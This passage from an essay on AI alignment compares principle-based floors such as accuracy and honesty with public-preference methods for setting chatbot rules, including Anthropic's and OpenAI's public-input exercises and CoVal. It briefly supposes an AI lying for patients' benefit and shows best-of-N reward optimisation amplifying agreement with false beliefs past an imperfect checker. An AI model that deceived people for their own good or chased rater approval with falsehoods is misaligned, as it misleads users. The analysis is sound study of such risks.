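Kazeev and Phan make a stronger case, because they look for principles that don't depend on anyone's vote. They propose a "floor" for all AI systems. Each system should be as competent as possible within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

| Principle | What to check it against |
|---|---|
| Competence | Results, such as whether a business plan produced a viable business |
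| Accuracy | The facts, using tests of calibration and forecasting |
| Honesty | The model's own probabilities, which its stated confidence should match |
| Lawfulness | Whether rules apply predictably and impersonally |

If these checks work, an unrepresentative pool of raters can't distort them. When most people who hold a false belief prefer the response that agrees with it, an accuracy test still marks that response wrong.

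Kazeev and Phan argue that even a perfect sample of human preferences would give the wrong target. They cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. In some countries, most adults think so. A chatbot that matched local opinion there would endorse hitting children, and weighting the raters better would only make the match closer. Beyond a minimum standard, Kazeev and Phan leave plenty to local preference, including tone and trade-offs such as growth versus conservation.

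They treat honesty as a limit rather than one goal among several, because a system that maximised good results could learn to lie for people's benefit. For example, it could exaggerate a treatment's chances of success to persuade patients to keep taking it.

Preferences still enter at several points. Kazeev and Phan note that advice about education could be scored by a student's later earnings, autonomy or contribution to civic cohesion. They let the user's goal determine which measure to use, so the system still has to find out what the user wants. They also concede that users would abandon a chatbot that refused to write a sales pitch, and they settle for a standard of integrity somewhat above that of the surrounding society. Under that standard, the chatbot may write the pitch but not invent a testimonial. Results can also be missing not at random, since someone whose business failed may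 never return to report it.

Some object that the floor is itself a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that every defence belongs to some tradition, but that each item on their list has an external benchmark, while views on gender roles do not. This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker for lawfulness, because they don't ask for obedience to every law, and someone has to decide which laws are exceptions.

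### Asking the public

Many choices about a chatbot's behaviour have no external benchmark, so some group has to write the principles. OpenAI says that dozens of its employees have contributed text to its Model Spec, that any employee can propose changes, and that people from several departments approve them. In survey terms, the sampling frame for authors is one company's staff, although OpenAI also considers outside feedback. Two developers have tried to involve the public more directly.

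In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform for group deliberation, to vote on rules or add their own. According to Anthropic's overview, the organisers then combined the submissions and votes into a constitution for training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tasks.

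The exercise showed that a developer can train a usable model on rules from the public. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public wants, because a model can score low on a bias test without doing so. Somebody also had to merge and reword the submissions, and a representative sample of voters can't prevent errors at that stage.

In 2025, OpenAI surveyed people to compare public views with its Model Spec. About a third of the participants lived in the US. They ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts and explained their choices, rather than voting directly on rules. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

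OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the written rules. A developer could test this by giving the model different rules and measuring how much agreement falls.

OpenAI drew up proposed changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and tested which new wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the participants' views and wrote proposals. Staff then reviewed the proposals, but OpenAI did not check the final versions with the participants.

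One adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever its subject. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a persuasive speech for an election candidate. OpenAI did not adopt two other ideas that were popular with participants, according to LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It rejected more tailored political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

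Those decisions may be sensible, because someone who ranks responses to a single prompt sees one tailored letter and has no reason to think about a campaign that sends millions. But the decisions also mean the public influenced the rules only as far as the company allowed.

In a January 2026 follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues used the reasons behind people's rankings, releasing criteria that participants in the same survey had rated or written. For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained after the researchers used language models to remove unusable entries.

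A response earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 8, it is worth 16 points. A criterion that one person adds and rates 8 is worth 8 points, because nobody else saw it. Sixteen people count only twice as much as one because the researchers chose to weight people by the fourth root of their number.

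A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt is about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Several criteria in the full version call for both sides of the argument, while another calls for a clear, one-sided stance. The shorter version keeps only the call for both sides. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Written criteria thus don't avoid the problem of pooling people who disagree, but readers can compare the two versions to see whose wishes were dropped, which they can't do with a reward model's single score.

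To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring response won a little over 60% of comparisons. The result was similar for the 297 who had not taken part before, which suggests that the criteria reflect more than their writers' tastes. The criteria still leave much of each person's choice unexplained. Hitzig and colleagues present them as participants' views rather than company policy and don't report any changes to the Model Spec.

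### What the rule-writers miss

The best argument for observed preferences is that they reveal needs nobody thought to write down. OpenAI says that real use contains many unusual cases that only appear at scale, and lists public feedback among the main reasons for updating its rules. In the 2025 survey, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one of the conversations, but the automated method missed it.

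Even a biased sample can be useful for this purpose. Estimating how many people have a need requires a representative sample, but one clear case is enough to show that the need exists. If a problem occurs in one conversation in a thousand, 3,000 randomly chosen conversations have a 95% chance of including it. The sample will still miss the problems of people who don't use the system.

Some preferences are also easier to demonstrate than to define. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that a March update reduced unnecessary caveats and improved the flow of conversation in response to user feedback. A rule against unnecessary caveats doesn't specify which ones are unnecessary, but examples of what annoys people can help identify them.

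According to the same notes, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of a reasoning model in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses. This case is less reassuring because users notice a delay immediately but may never notice an error that longer thinking would have caught. It resembles the gap between what people click on and what they endorse.

Rodemann and colleagues accept that learning from human feedback can improve performance, and that principles may need testing in real settings. They would use human data mainly as a secondary check. Where a rule offers clear guarantees, they want supporters of empirical methods to explain why those methods are needed. This demand is reasonable for arithmetic, where a program can check the answer, but it helps less with tone, because no rule can guarantee that a reader will find a reply kind.

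### Combining rules and preferences

Developers already use preference data alongside written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) examines whether models follow such principles. OpenAI says different aspects of behaviour often require different training techniques. In a 2026 experiment, it trained a model mostly on standard reinforcement learning data, with a small share of data about beneficial traits.

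How a developer combines a rule with preferences can matter as much as the rule itself. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to a response that agrees with a user's false belief, 0.6 to a gentle correction and 0.2 to a blunt one. If the developer subtracts a penalty for falsehood, agreement still wins unless the penalty exceeds 0.4, so the size of the penalty needed depends on the raters' bias. If the developer instead discards false responses and then applies the reward, the gentle correction wins however much the raters liked agreement, because their preferences then affect only the choice between the two corrections.

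This works only as well as the program or person that applies the rule. In the earlier example of best-of-N sampling, the model agreed with the false belief in 20% of its responses, and choosing the highest-scoring of 16 raised this to 97%. Now add a checker that discards false responses but misses one in twenty. Only 1% of all responses are both false and overlooked, yet the chance that at least one of the 16 slips through is

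1 − 0.99^16 ≈ 15%

and whenever one does, the reward model selects it. The rule removes most of the bias, but optimisation makes the checker's mistakes fifteen times as common in the output. With a checker that misses one false response in 200, the figure would fall to 1.6%.
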